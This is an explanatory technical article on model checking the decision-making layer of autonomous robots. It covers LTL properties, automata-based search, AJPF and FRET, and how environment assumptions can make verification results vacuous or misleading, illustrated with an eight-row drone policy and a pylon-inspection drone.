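# Model checking autonomous agents in robotics: what it proves and what it leaves unverified

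## What a model checker does with a robot's decisions

Model checking is an automatic method for finding out whether a system can break a stated requirement. An engineer supplies a model, which is a finite description of the system's states and the moves between them, and a property, which is the requirement written as a logical formula. The model checker then searches every possible run of the model and either reports that the property holds in all of them or returns a run in which it fails. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed the method in the early 1980s, as did Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently. Engineers now use it on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers.

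In robotics, people usually apply model checking to the agent, the software component that chooses a robot's high-level actions, such as when to take off, turn back or abandon a mission.

### Where the decisions sit

The software of an autonomous robot usually comes in layers. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet describe a typical chain of these layers. Perception turns raw sensor data into statements about the world, such as that the battery is below its threshold or that a drone has reached its destination. Decision making uses those statements to pick a high-level action such as "take off" or "land". Motion planning and control turns the action into a path, and the path into motor commands.

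Other authors divide the stack differently. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) puts an agent on top of continuous control, with the hardware underneath. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, describes, from the bottom up, software that drives the hardware, middleware that connects the pieces, and decision making. All of them give decision making its own layer, which is the one people normally model check.

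The reason is mostly size. A position or a motor speed varies continuously, so a model that tracked exact values would have infinitely many states. The agent seldom needs exact values. Fisher and colleagues point out that it may act when some quantity reaches a threshold, but it relies on the control layer to send a yes-or-no alert. In their example of an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot flies to the destination the agent has chosen, and the agent has nothing more to do until a fault occurs or the destination changes. They recommend mathematical analysis and simulation testing for the control layer, and tests in real environments for the hardware.

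A model checker can verify a robot's choices but not their effects. For example, a rescue robot may be allowed to leave an area only when it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. A model checker can prove that the agent always obeys this rule. If a survivor lies under rubble where the sensors cannot reach, the robot will still leave, and the proof will still be correct. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to show that the agent never knowingly picks a bad option, and they leave the accuracy of its beliefs to other kinds of analysis.

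The approach also requires a separate decision component to check. A single neural network that maps camera images directly to motor commands has no such component.

### States and runs

Dinh and Holvoet checked decision software that runs on a real drone used to inspect pylons. To explain their method, they also give a toy version small enough to work through by hand. The toy version is a policy, which is a table that assigns a set of actions to every combination of values the agent can receive. The toy drone has three variables with two values each, so its table has eight rows.

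| State | Flying or landed | Destination | Battery | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | landed | not reached | above threshold | take off |
| 2 | landed | not reached | below threshold | none |
| 3 | flying | not reached | above threshold | navigate to point |
| 4 | flying | not reached | below threshold | land |
| 5 | flying | reached | above threshold | land |
| 6 | flying | reached | below threshold | land |
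| 7 | landed | reached | above threshold | none |
| 8 | landed | reached | below threshold | none |

A state is a complete description of the system at one moment. *Verification*, by Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, defines it this way for programs. The toy drone's state is the three values in a row, which determine its action. A transition is a move from one state to the next. Here it represents one decision cycle, in which the drone updates its variables and looks up what to do, for example every 100 milliseconds. A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in a permitted starting state and follows the transitions. Real missions end, so by convention a finished run repeats its last state forever.

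Dinh and Holvoet begin by letting every variable in the toy drone's model take any of its values at each step. Each of the eight states can therefore lead to all eight, itself included, which gives the model 64 transitions. Many of its runs are unrealistic. In some, the drone is landed at one moment and airborne a tenth of a second later without having ordered a take-off. These runs don't undermine a passing result, because a property that holds in every run of the model also holds in the realistic ones. When a property fails, somebody has to check whether the offending run could really happen, and may then add an environment assumption, a stated limit on what the world can do.

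### Always, eventually, until

Engineers write most properties of this kind in a temporal logic, which has operators for time. In the linear-time version, LTL, a formula describes a single run, and a model satisfies the formula if every one of its runs does. Engineers mainly use three LTL operators.

"Always p", written □p, is true of a run if p holds at every step. The rule that the drone must never take off with a low battery becomes □(take off → battery above threshold).

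"Eventually p", written ◇p, is true if p holds at some step, now or later. For example, ◇(destination reached) means that the drone reaches its destination at some point. The formula sets no deadline, so a run satisfies it however late the drone arrives.

The formula p U q, read "p until q", is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before that one. An operator who wants a drone to stay on the ground until it has permission might write (not flying) U permission. This is slightly stronger than the English because it requires permission to arrive at some point, so a drone that stays on the ground but never receives permission violates it. Esparza and colleagues handle the same difficulty in a rule about two competing processes by adding an alternative, and the same addition works here: ((not flying) U permission) or □(not flying).

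The other two operators can be defined using "until". "Eventually q" means "true until q", and "always p" means that "not p" never happens. Operators can also be nested, and their order matters. For a patrol robot, □◇(at charger) requires it to keep returning to its charger forever, while ◇□(at charger) requires it to go there at some point and never leave.

In their Turing lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) distinguish safety properties ("nothing bad happens") from liveness properties ("something good happens"). The rule against taking off on a low battery is a safety property, and reaching the destination is a liveness property. One take-off on a low battery is enough to refute the safety property, but refuting the liveness property takes an infinite run in which the drone never arrives, because after any finite flight it might still arrive later.

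If a run breaks the property, the model checker returns it to the engineer as a counterexample. Clarke writes in the lecture that some people use model checking just for this feature.

### How the search works

In the 1980s, Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper worked out the standard method for checking infinitely many infinite runs against an LTL formula. Vardi explains it in full in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*.

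The checker first negates the required property, φ. The formula "not φ" describes exactly the runs that would violate the requirement, and the checker then tries to find one such run in the model or show that there is none.

Next, the model checker translates "not φ" into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads a run one state at a time and changes its own internal state as it reads. Some of these internal states are designated as accepting. A run never ends, so there is no final state to determine whether the machine accepts it. Vardi instead pictures a green light that is on whenever the machine is in an accepting state, and the machine accepts the run if the light comes on infinitely many times.

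The checker then combines the automaton with the model. Each state of the combination pairs a model state with an automaton state, and the two advance together. Tripakis (2019), in the lecture slides *LTL Model Checking*, compares the automaton to a watchdog that observes the design as it runs. A path through the combination that visits an accepting state of the automaton infinitely often is a run of the model that violates φ.

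The model checker then searches for such a path. Because there are finitely many pairs, a path that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must visit at least one of them twice, so it contains a loop. Conversely, any loop through an accepting pair can be repeated forever. The checker therefore only needs to search a finite graph for an accepting pair that can be reached from a starting pair and has a path back to itself. If it finds one, the route to the loop followed by the loop is the counterexample. If there is none, every run of the model satisfies φ.

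Negating the formula φ before building the automaton saves a good deal of work, because it adds only one symbol to the formula. Vardi notes that the straightforward way of building the automaton for φ and then complementing it gives an automaton doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The time for the whole check grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially with the length of the formula, which is tolerable because formulas tend to be short. Most of the practical difficulty comes from the size of the models, which tend to be large.

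### Checking the eight-row policy

The take-off rule is □(take off → battery above threshold). Its negation is ◇(take off and battery below threshold), which means that at some step the drone takes off on a low battery. The automaton for the negation needs two states. It starts in "waiting" and stays there until it reads a model state in which the policy selects take-off while the battery is below the threshold. It then moves to "alarm", which is accepting, and stays there permanently. The model has eight states, so there are sixteen pairs of a model state and an automaton state.

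Any of the eight states can come first and any can follow any other, so the checker has to consider them all. In state 1 the policy orders take-off, but the battery is above the threshold, so the automaton keeps waiting. State 2 differs only in that the battery is low, and the policy orders nothing. In state 3 the drone is on its way and the policy orders it to navigate. In states 4, 5 and 6 the policy orders it to land. In states 7 and 8 the drone is at its destination and does nothing. The battery is low in states 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the policy doesn't order take-off in any of them, so the automaton never leaves "waiting". The search reaches eight of the sixteen pairs, and none is accepting, so there is no accepting loop, which means the drone never takes off with a low battery.

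The model does not satisfy ◇(destination reached). The negation is □(destination not reached), and its automaton has a single accepting state that can read only states 1 to 4. These states allow two loops. In one, state 2 repeats for ever, so the drone sits on the ground with a low battery and the policy gives no order. In the other, state 3 repeats for ever, so the drone navigates towards its destination and never gets there. The two counterexamples call for different responses. The first raises the question of who charges the battery, which concerns the mission. The second shows that the model doesn't state that flying towards a place ever brings the drone closer to it.

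Small changes in a rule's wording can also change the result. "The drone never flies with a low battery" sounds much like the rule that passed, but it fails at state 4 because the battery can run low during flight. The policy can then only order a landing.

The take-off result is unusually robust because it depends only on the table, not on how one state leads to another, so no behaviour of the wind or the motors could invalidate it. It does depend on the variables being right, and Dinh and Holvoet state that they assume the drone always monitors them correctly. If a faulty gauge reports an empty battery as full, the real drone will take off anyway, while the property still holds in the model. A battery that drops below the threshold just after an update will also count as "above" until the next update. The check also does not show whether the threshold leaves enough charge to get home.

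Dinh and Holvoet compared five model checkers on the policy for the real pylon drone. The policy has 17 actions and 16 variables with 221,184 possible combinations of values, too many for anyone to check by hand.

### Testing and theorem proving

A test checks a single run of a program. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that testing and simulation take a long time and still examine only part of the state space, so they cannot support conclusions about the whole program; field tests can also endanger people and hardware. A newer survey, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

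This objection holds for the toy drone's take-off rule, because a tester could feed the policy all eight inputs, and a computer could do the same with all 221,184 rows of the full policy. Properties that span time are harder to test. Ten decision cycles, or one second of operation at 100 milliseconds each, allow 8¹⁰ different sequences of states, a little over a billion. A tester who tried them all would still not have tested the eleventh cycle. The model checker covers runs of every length by exploring a graph with eight states and 64 transitions instead of listing the runs one by one. But testing can exercise the actual code on the actual robot, while a checker given a separately written model examines only the model.

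Theorem proving reaches general conclusions by a different method, in which a person, usually with the help of software, constructs a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification. In the Turing lecture by Clarke and colleagues, Emerson recalls that early proofs of this kind were tedious, demanded ingenuity and did not scale to large programs. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) describes theorem proving as interactive and highly flexible, and model checking as fully automatic but confined to "very small domains". "Very small" seems too harsh, since Emerson puts the limit of plain enumeration at about a million states, and compact representations of the state graph go far beyond that. Still, the flexibility of theorem proving is useful for robots wherever continuous motion matters. For example, Luckcuck and colleagues include a proof, made with the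 prover KeYmaera, that a ground robot does not collide with stationary or moving obstacles, which an eight-row table of yes-or-no facts could not express.

Roboticists have mostly chosen model checking, which is automatic, over theorem proving. Of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving, and some used more than one approach. The reviewers searched for both methods by name, so their figures are a poor guide to how either compares with methods they did not search for. Luckcuck and colleagues found the same preference in 2019. They suspected that theorem provers are harder to master, and that developers without a background in formal methods find model checking easier to trust because it resembles exhaustive testing.

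A positive result from a model checker has the form M ⊨ φ, meaning that the model M satisfies the property φ. The model, the property and the check can each be wrong. The model may lack a row that a programmer added last week, or may treat an unreliable sensor as reliable. The property may forbid take-off below a set battery charge when the operator wanted enough charge for the return flight. The checker itself can have bugs, and some checkers examine only runs up to a set length, so they miss longer counterexamples.

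## Writing the properties a robot must satisfy

The pylon drone that Dinh and Holvoet checked had to meet four requirements. It must always land in a predefined landing zone. It must never fly without permission. It must always notify the human operator when the battery is low, when something blocks the drone, when the communication link degrades or when obstacle detection fails. In normal circumstances, it should eventually complete the inspection. Model checking requires writing these as formulas, which means settling questions that the English wording doesn't answer.

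### From English to formulas

In a companion paper, Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, give formulas for three of the four. The landing requirement becomes

□(altitude = 0 → distance to landing location = 0)

which means that whenever the drone is on the ground, it is at the landing location. The formula covers every landing, but it also covers the time before the first take-off. A drone that starts anywhere else violates it, so Dinh and Holvoet add the assumption that the drone starts at the landing location.

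The permission requirement becomes

□(altitude > 0 → O(mission start))

The temporal operator O, "once", makes O p true if p held at some earlier step. The formula therefore allows the drone to be in the air only if the drone's operator has already sent the start signal. If the signal never comes, the drone has to stay on the ground, as with the two-part "until" formula in the previous section. But one signal is enough for all later flights, so the formula still holds if the drone's operator aborts the mission and the drone takes off again the next day without a new signal.

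Completion is written as ◇(point index = 3), where the point index counts the inspection points the drone has reached, and the model has three such points. The formula leaves out the words "in normal circumstances", which become separate assumptions, for example that the operator starts the mission and never aborts it.

The companion paper gives no formula for the notification requirement, which could be written in at least two ways. For the battery, the formula □(battery low → notify) concerns only the policy, which must order a notification in the same decision cycle. The formula □(battery low → ◇ operator notified) requires the message to reach the operator eventually, so it also depends on the radio link. This second formula is satisfied even if the message arrives after the robot has crashed.

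Landing and permission are safety properties, and completion is a liveness property. Notification is a safety property in the first version and a liveness property in the second. A specification usually needs both kinds. For example, a drone that stays in its landing zone forever satisfies the landing and permission requirements, and only the completion requirement rules it out.

### The world or the agent's beliefs

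An engineer also has to decide what the formulas describe. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) argue for writing them about the agent's beliefs. They replace the safety property □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that", and the liveness property ◇good with ◇B good.

Dennis and colleagues check properties of the agent's beliefs mainly because nobody can model the real world accurately enough to prove □¬bad. Any model of wind, rubble or human behaviour rests on simplifications, and these are buried in the model's code, where the people who rely on the result may never find them. A property of beliefs needs no such model. The checker gives the agent every combination of inputs it could receive and examines what the agent chooses in each case. There are finitely many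 choices, so ordinary model checkers can handle them, and engineers can check one agent at a time and combine the results later. Dennis and colleagues also have a particular use in mind, in which an agent replaces a human pilot or operator on top of a control system that people already trust, so the check needs to establish whether the agent decides as the human would have with the same information.

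As the rescue robot example showed, a property about a robot's beliefs can hold even when false beliefs lead the robot to act wrongly. Dennis and colleagues connect beliefs to the real world through explicit assumptions. For a rescue robot on a three-by-three grid, they used a model checker to show that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then used an automatic theorem prover to derive that the robot actually finds the human, assuming that its sensors and motors work and that the human stays still. The proof fails if the human can move.

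Dinh and Holvoet take a middle position. Their formulas refer to the numbers that perception software outputs, such as altitude, before other code converts them into symbols such as "landed". Because their model includes that code, model checking can reveal a wrong threshold in it, which checking a property of beliefs alone would miss.

Engineers often make this choice while wording the requirement, before they write any formula. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a separate safety agent for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. The original requirement, "the robot shall maintain a safe distance from obstacles", is about the world. It was turned into a rule that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. An agent can guarantee that it orders a stop when it detects something, but not that the robot keeps a safe distance, because the sensor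 may miss the obstacle or the robot may need more than 5 cm to brake.

### The AJPF property language

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a model checker for BDI agents, which are programs written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. It runs the agent program itself. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) defines AJPF's property language, which adds five operators to LTL.

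| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | f follows from the beliefs of agent ag |
| G(ag, f) | f is one of ag's goals |
| I(ag, f) | f is one of ag's goals, and ag has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and ag took it |
| P(f) | f is a percept (something an agent could sense) that holds in the environment |

In each case f is a single fact or action without variables, such as at(2,1). The rescue robot's rule about leaving, with s for the searching robot, becomes

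□(B(s, can_leave) → (B(s, found) ∨ B(s, area_empty)))

The language has no "for every", so a property about every square of a three-by-three grid has to list all nine. It also does not allow nested beliefs, so an engineer cannot write a property about what one robot believes another robot believes.

The intention operator is useful when the agent controls its choice but not the outcome. In the rescue example, a second robot lifts rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. Dennis and colleagues proved that once the robot believes a person is at some position, it eventually either intends to free the person or believes that the person is free. They could not have proved that it eventually believes the person is free, because the sensors may never report this.

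The drone's permission requirement could be written as □(A(drone, take_off) → B(drone, permission)). The action operator A refers to the last action, so it stays true after take-off until another action changes the environment. If the drone stops believing it has permission during that interval, the property fails, even if the drone believed it had permission when it took off.

### When the agent has no view

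Suppose an agent has no information about whether a path is blocked. It does not believe that the path is blocked, so ¬B(blocked) is true, but it does not believe that the path is clear either, so B(¬blocked) is false. A safety property that requires only ¬B(blocked) before the robot moves therefore lets it drive on without any information, while one that requires B(¬blocked) makes it first obtain evidence that the path is clear.

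Dennis and colleagues write □B¬bad, which means that the agent always believes nothing bad happens, but gloss it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is □¬B bad. The published AJPF grammar permits only the second formula, because B must apply to an atomic fact and "not bad" isn't one. An engineer who wants the first, stronger property can give the agent a positive fact, such as path_clear, and require the agent to believe it before moving.

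Closed-world negation makes the problem worse. Under this convention, a program counts a fact as not believed if it can't derive the fact from the agent's beliefs. This causes harm only when the program turns a missing belief into a positive one, as the rescue robot's program does. When the robot is in a square and does not believe a human is there, its plan adds the belief that the square is empty. After the last square, the robot concludes that the whole area is empty and that it may leave. A robot with a dead sensor takes the same steps as a robot with a working sensor in an empty area, and the rule about leaving holds for both.

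Dinh and Holvoet mention a remedy for their kind of policy: giving a variable such as "flying or landed" a third value, "unknown". The policy then has to specify what the drone does when the value is unknown, and a property can refer to that case.

### Passing because nothing happened

A formula of the form □(trigger → response) holds vacuously in any model where the trigger never occurs. The rescue robot learns about humans only from its sensors, so if the model supplies no sensor input, the robot never believes it has found anyone. The property "if the searcher finds a human, it eventually sends a message to the lifter" would then pass even if a programmer had deleted the code that sends the message. Dennis and colleagues avoid this by having the model randomly report either a human or no human each time the robot asks for input.

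To detect a vacuous pass, the engineer checks the property □¬trigger, which means that the trigger never occurs. This check should fail, with a counterexample run in which the trigger occurs. For the toy drone's take-off rule, the engineer would check □¬(take off), which fails immediately in state 1, where the drone is on the ground with a charged battery.

Assumptions can cause the same problem. Dinh and Holvoet check a property in the form "assumptions → property", which is true of every run that breaks an assumption. For the completion requirement, they need to assume that nothing blocks the drone forever. As printed, this assumption requires that from some step onwards the drone is always flying to a point, has reached fewer than three points, and is getting closer, all at once. No run can meet that and also reach the third point, so the completion property could pass only if no run met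 the assumptions. They presumably meant that *if* the drone is flying to a remaining point, it gets closer, and the error may be only in the printed paper. A quick test for this kind of error is to keep the assumptions and replace the property with "false". If the check still passes, no run meets the assumptions.

### Formulas weaker than the requirement

An engineer soon notices a formula that is too strong, because the checker returns a counterexample. For example, Dennis and colleagues misplace a bracket in the printed expansion of their property about visiting all nine squares. The expanded version requires the robot to visit every square after any step at which it does not believe it sees a human. A robot that finds someone in the second square and stops would violate it, so checking that version would reveal the error.

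A formula that is too weak gives no such warning. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write ◇(kitchen ∧ ◇ office). But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. If the office must not come first, the formula needs a second part, (¬office) U kitchen.

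An engineer can find such gaps by changing the model so that it clearly breaks the requirement, then running the check again. If row 2 of the toy drone's table makes it take off on a low battery, the take-off rule should fail, and it does. But if the pylon drone takes off a second time after an abort, without a new start signal, the permission formula still passes. The engineer has to decide whether one permission was meant to last for ever.

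### Requirements nobody wrote down

Planted faults can also expose a missing requirement. Suppose someone deletes the order to land from row 4 of the toy drone's table, so that a drone with a low battery mid-flight does nothing. The take-off rule still passes, because it covers only take-offs. If no property fails after a dangerous change, the list of properties is incomplete.

This only works for faults that somebody thinks of planting, so engineers also look outside the model. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reviews four projects, including an aircraft engine controller for which an industrial partner supplied 14 written requirements. The researchers expanded these to 42 after talking to the partner's experts and reading 20 test cases. The 28 additions refined the original 14 with details that the experts knew or that were implicit in the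 tests. Counterexamples can also help, and Dinh and Holvoet report that theirs revealed possible failures they had not thought of when designing the drone.

### Structured English and mission patterns

Farrell and colleagues wrote their requirements in FRET, a free NASA tool. Users fill in a sentence template, whose main fields are scope, condition, component, timing and response, and the tool generates the temporal logic. The most detailed account of its use on a robot is *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), which turns 146 English requirements for a robot that helps people dress into 117 distinct formal ones. The English requirements all came from an analysis of what could go wrong. The work took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, and "a high level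 of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The expert based these numbers on experience from laboratory experiments.

The template has a field for timing, but people can leave it empty. FRET then defaults to "eventually", the weakest option, as it did for four of the 117 requirements. Most of the others use "immediately" or "before". "Before" suits rules like the drone's permission requirement, and the generated formula correctly covers the case where permission is never granted.

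Users still have to read the generated formula. One requirement for the dressing robot is "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". With X for "at the next step", FRET turns it into

□((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

The first part of the formula applies when tracking changes from working to lost, and the second applies if tracking is already lost at the start. Neither part applies while tracking stays lost, so a robot satisfies the formula even if it stops for one step and then moves again while still unable to track the person. Another requirement may forbid this restart. The current requirement would forbid it by itself if it used "whenever" instead of "upon".

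FRET can also check whether any robot could satisfy a set of requirements together. Chakraborty and colleagues found two conflicts this way. One requirement, that the robot confirm a command at once when there is ambiguity or risk, conflicted with two others that have it use several input channels before confirming. They proposed a new wording but did not report whether it removed the conflicts. The check also failed at the first time step in four of their six categories, because the requirements did not properly describe the robot's initial state. The check is good at finding sets of requirements that demand too much, but not at finding missing requirements, because leaving one out only makes a set easier to satisfy.

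These studies are reports by experienced users, and Marie Farrell co-wrote all three FRET papers cited here. The studies show that people can write robot requirements in FRET and that doing so reveals ambiguities. They do not compare FRET's formulas with ones written by hand.

Menghi and colleagues offer ready-made formulas instead. They collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and grouped them into 22 patterns for visiting, patrolling, avoiding and reacting, each with a template in temporal logic. "Sequenced visit" is the weak kitchen-and-office formula, and "ordered visit" adds the requirement that the robot stay out of the office until it has been to the kitchen. "Strict ordered visit" also forbids a second trip to the kitchen before the office. The patterns could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing mission specifications, or 92 percent, and real robots carried out plans generated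 from five missions defined with Bosch and PAL Robotics. The 92 percent measures only whether a suitable pattern exists. An engineer who picks "sequenced visit" when the customer meant "ordered visit" will still get the wrong formula, although the catalogue makes it easier to compare the two.

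## Stating what the environment may do

A robot's next decision depends on its sensor readings and on whether its last action worked, so a model checker needs a description of both the agent and the world. An engineer can let every input take any value at any time, restrict the inputs with explicit assumptions, or model the world in detail. The choice affects how many false alarms the check raises, which faults it can miss, and how easily a reader can see what the result depends on.

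### Any input at any time

In a keynote paper, Dennis illustrates unrestricted inputs with an agent that has two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. The checker tests the agent on all four combinations of obstacle and path. If the programmer forgot to specify which rule takes priority when both are present, the agent may follow the path towards the obstacle, and the check fails. Dennis reports that wrong priorities between simultaneous events are typical of the errors this method finds.

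Dennis and colleagues found similar errors in an agent that controls a satellite, after testing it in simulation and on physical test hardware. The agent did not properly handle a thruster that broke after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, or one that broke again after a repair. They added plans for these cases.

As with the toy drone, unrestricted inputs cause false alarms but don't hide faults. They also make the number of states grow quickly. For the satellite, a check without thruster failures covered 33 states in ten seconds, while a similar check in which any of three thrusters could fail covered 16,609 states in 79 minutes.

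Even unrestricted inputs require some assumptions, because somebody has to list the inputs and decide when they can change. In the satellite model, inputs change only when the agent acts, as if its reasoning took no time. The agent also receives only messages that the other agents' code could send. Dennis and colleagues point out that this excludes corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents.

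### Assumptions and detailed models

An explicit assumption about the environment removes false alarms and makes the model smaller. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports the reduction for a cruise-control agent with four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, and whether the driver is braking or accelerating. With all 16 combinations allowed at any time, the check covered 7,378 states in about 12 minutes. Two assumptions reduced this to 2,947 states and four and a half minutes. For an agent driving a simulated Mars rover, the unrestricted check ran out of memory, while a check with nine assumptions finished in 51 seconds.

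If an assumption is false, the check can miss real faults, and it is not always obvious which assumptions are safe. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), which gives a shorter account of the cruise-control work, assumes that the driver never presses both pedals at once. Dennis and colleagues had allowed for that case in an earlier cruise-control study, partly because a faulty sensor could report it even if no driver did it.

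A modeller can also describe the environment in more detail. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) models a single drone with a draining battery as it moves step by step through a bounded three-dimensional space with obstacles and no-fly zones. Such a model can be used to check quantities, such as whether the charge lasts for the whole route, and it raises few false alarms because most of its runs look realistic.

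However, a model's code can easily hide its assumptions, as Dennis and colleagues warned. For example, a line that subtracts one unit of charge at every step also rules out any rise in the battery reading during flight, without anyone having to state that assumption. Dinh and Holvoet make the same objection to simplified worlds such as grids. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues complain that most methods for verifying BDI agents cover only some of the environments an agent could meet, and propose defining the environment explicitly.

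### Landing on a low battery

The toy drone's eight-row policy shows how an engineer arrives at assumptions. The property is that if the battery is low, the drone eventually lands:

□(low → ◇ landed)

With unrestricted inputs the check fails, even though the policy orders a landing in states 4 and 6, the only states where the drone can be in the air with a low battery. The counterexample repeats state 4 forever. The policy orders the drone to land in every cycle, but the drone never reaches the ground because nothing in the model requires an order to land to result in a landing.

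Dinh and Holvoet use an assumption for this: if the drone keeps executing the landing action, it will eventually be on the ground. As a formula, this is

□(□ land → ◇ landed)

where "□ land" means that the policy orders a landing at every step from then on. This rules out the first counterexample, but the check still fails. In the new counterexample, the drone alternates between states 4 and 3:

| Cycle | State | Battery reading | Order |
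|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | low | land |
| 2 | 3 | above threshold | navigate to point |
| 3 | 4 | low | land |
| 4 | 3 | above threshold | navigate to point |

Each time the drone begins to descend, the reading rises above the threshold and the policy sends the drone back on its mission, and this repeats forever. The assumption doesn't rule out this run, because it only covers a drone that keeps trying to land. The checker might also return a run with one low reading followed by state 3 forever.

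This could happen to a real drone. A gauge that estimates charge from voltage can read low while the motors are working hard and recover when they draw less current. An engineer who believes that the real gauge doesn't do this can add a second assumption, that a low reading in flight stays low until the drone lands. With X for "at the next step", it is

□((flying ∧ low) → X(low ∨ landed))

The property now holds. Suppose the battery is low at some step. If the drone is on the ground, it has already landed. If it is in the air, it is in state 4 or 6, and the policy orders it to land. At the next step it is either on the ground or still in the air with a low battery, in which case the policy repeats the order. So the drone either lands eventually or stays in the air and receives the order at every step, and the first assumption rules out the second possibility.

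The second assumption applies only in flight, so the reading can rise once the drone is on the ground. The result therefore allows the drone to take off, get a low reading, land, recover and take off again for ever, because every low reading still leads to a landing.

Instead of adding the second assumption, the engineer could change the software so that it remembers a low reading until the drone has landed. The checker could then verify this behaviour as part of the program, and the result would no longer depend on the gauge. The battery monitor that Dinh and Holvoet describe for the real drone has no such memory and returns to "ok" when the reading does. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) divides the errors behind counterexamples into errors in the specification, the model and the design. The alternating run is a reason to add an assumption only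 if the error is in the model, because the real gauge never alternates like this. The error could instead be in the specification, if the customer is happy for the drone to continue when its battery recovers, or in the design, if the policy needs a memory.

### The pylon drone's assumptions

Dinh and Holvoet used the same loop for the pylon drone. They first checked each property with no assumptions. When the checker returned a counterexample, they looked for an assumption that would rule it out, added it and ran the check again, until the property held. Some assumptions also came from their knowledge of the application. Different properties needed different assumptions, so each result has its own list of conditions. A real inspection could break any of these:

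| Assumption | An event that would break it |
|---|---|
| The drone starts on the ground at a landing zone | The crew launches it from a nearby field |
| It changes location only while flying | Somebody picks it up and carries it |
| It changes between flying and landed only by executing "take off" or "land" | It crashes |
| The operator never withdraws permission to start | A helicopter enters the area |
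| The communication link is never lost | The pylon blocks the signal |
| If it keeps trying to land, it eventually lands | Something blocks the landing zone |
| From some point on, obstacle detection never fails | The sensor breaks permanently |

The assumption that excludes crashes matters most for the requirement that the drone always land in a predefined landing zone. If a motor fails over a field, the drone comes down outside the zone without having executed "land". That run breaks the assumption, so it doesn't count as a violation of the requirement. The companion paper contains a similar formula and assumes that the drone's location changes only when it is flying to a place or under manual control. This excludes runs in which a gust of wind pushes the drone off the landing zone during its descent.

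These assumptions are reasonable for checking a policy, because no choice of high-level action can repair a motor. Some are also unavoidable, since the drone can't notify its operator over a lost link. But a customer who hears only that "the drone always lands in its landing zone" will probably think the result covers wind.

### Assuming the problem away

An engineer can make almost any check pass by adding enough assumptions. Ferrando and colleagues demonstrated the danger of this with their cruise-control agent. The original agent accelerated for the driver only when it was safe, and braked in unsafe conditions even if the driver was pressing the accelerator. Ferrando and colleagues removed both restrictions because many people think an autonomous car should not override its driver.

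They then checked whether, once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually either believe so again or be braking. This failed with unrestricted inputs, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions can prevent the car from ever braking. It passed once they assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. In their simulator, they could then crash the car by accelerating when it was unsafe. The assumption had excluded the driver's most dangerous behaviour in unsafe conditions, which is where the property mainly matters.

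They also assume that the car never reaches the speed limit unless the driver has accelerated earlier. This excludes runs in which the agent reaches the speed limit by itself, although that is the agent's initial goal. The counterexample about the driver does not involve the speed limit, so an engineer could try the check without this assumption.

An assumption can also hide faults in the agent itself. To prove that their satellite reaches its position despite a broken thruster, Dennis and colleagues assume that the agent never believes it has aborted because of thruster failure. They describe this as assuming that the thruster is always fixable. But aborting is the agent's own decision, so if a bug made it abort when the thruster was fixable, the assumption would exclude that run from the proof too.

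Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice because they may conflict only in some situations. Suppose one engineer assumes that the toy drone is always on the ground one cycle after an order to land, and another assumes that it is always still in the air then. No run with a landing order can satisfy both assumptions. The low-battery property then passes because the drone never has a low battery in flight in the remaining runs. Replacing the property with "false", the test from the previous section, doesn't reveal the problem because a run in which the drone stays on the ground forever satisfies both assumptions.

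The previous section's check for vacuous passes reveals the problem, as long as the engineer keeps the assumptions. For the toy drone, the formula to check is □¬(flying ∧ low), which should fail. It fails under the two assumptions from the low-battery example. One possible counterexample is state 4 followed by state 2 for ever, in which the drone is flying with a low battery, then lands and stays down. Under the contradictory pair, the formula passes, which shows that the low-battery result is vacuous. The same check also reveals the problem if an engineer assumes that the battery never runs low in flight.

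The engineer can also remove the assumptions one at a time. If the property still holds without an assumption, the result doesn't need it. If the property fails, the counterexample shows a run that the assumption had ruled out, and someone who knows the robot can judge whether that run could happen. In the low-battery example, removing either assumption brings back one of the earlier counterexamples, so both are necessary.

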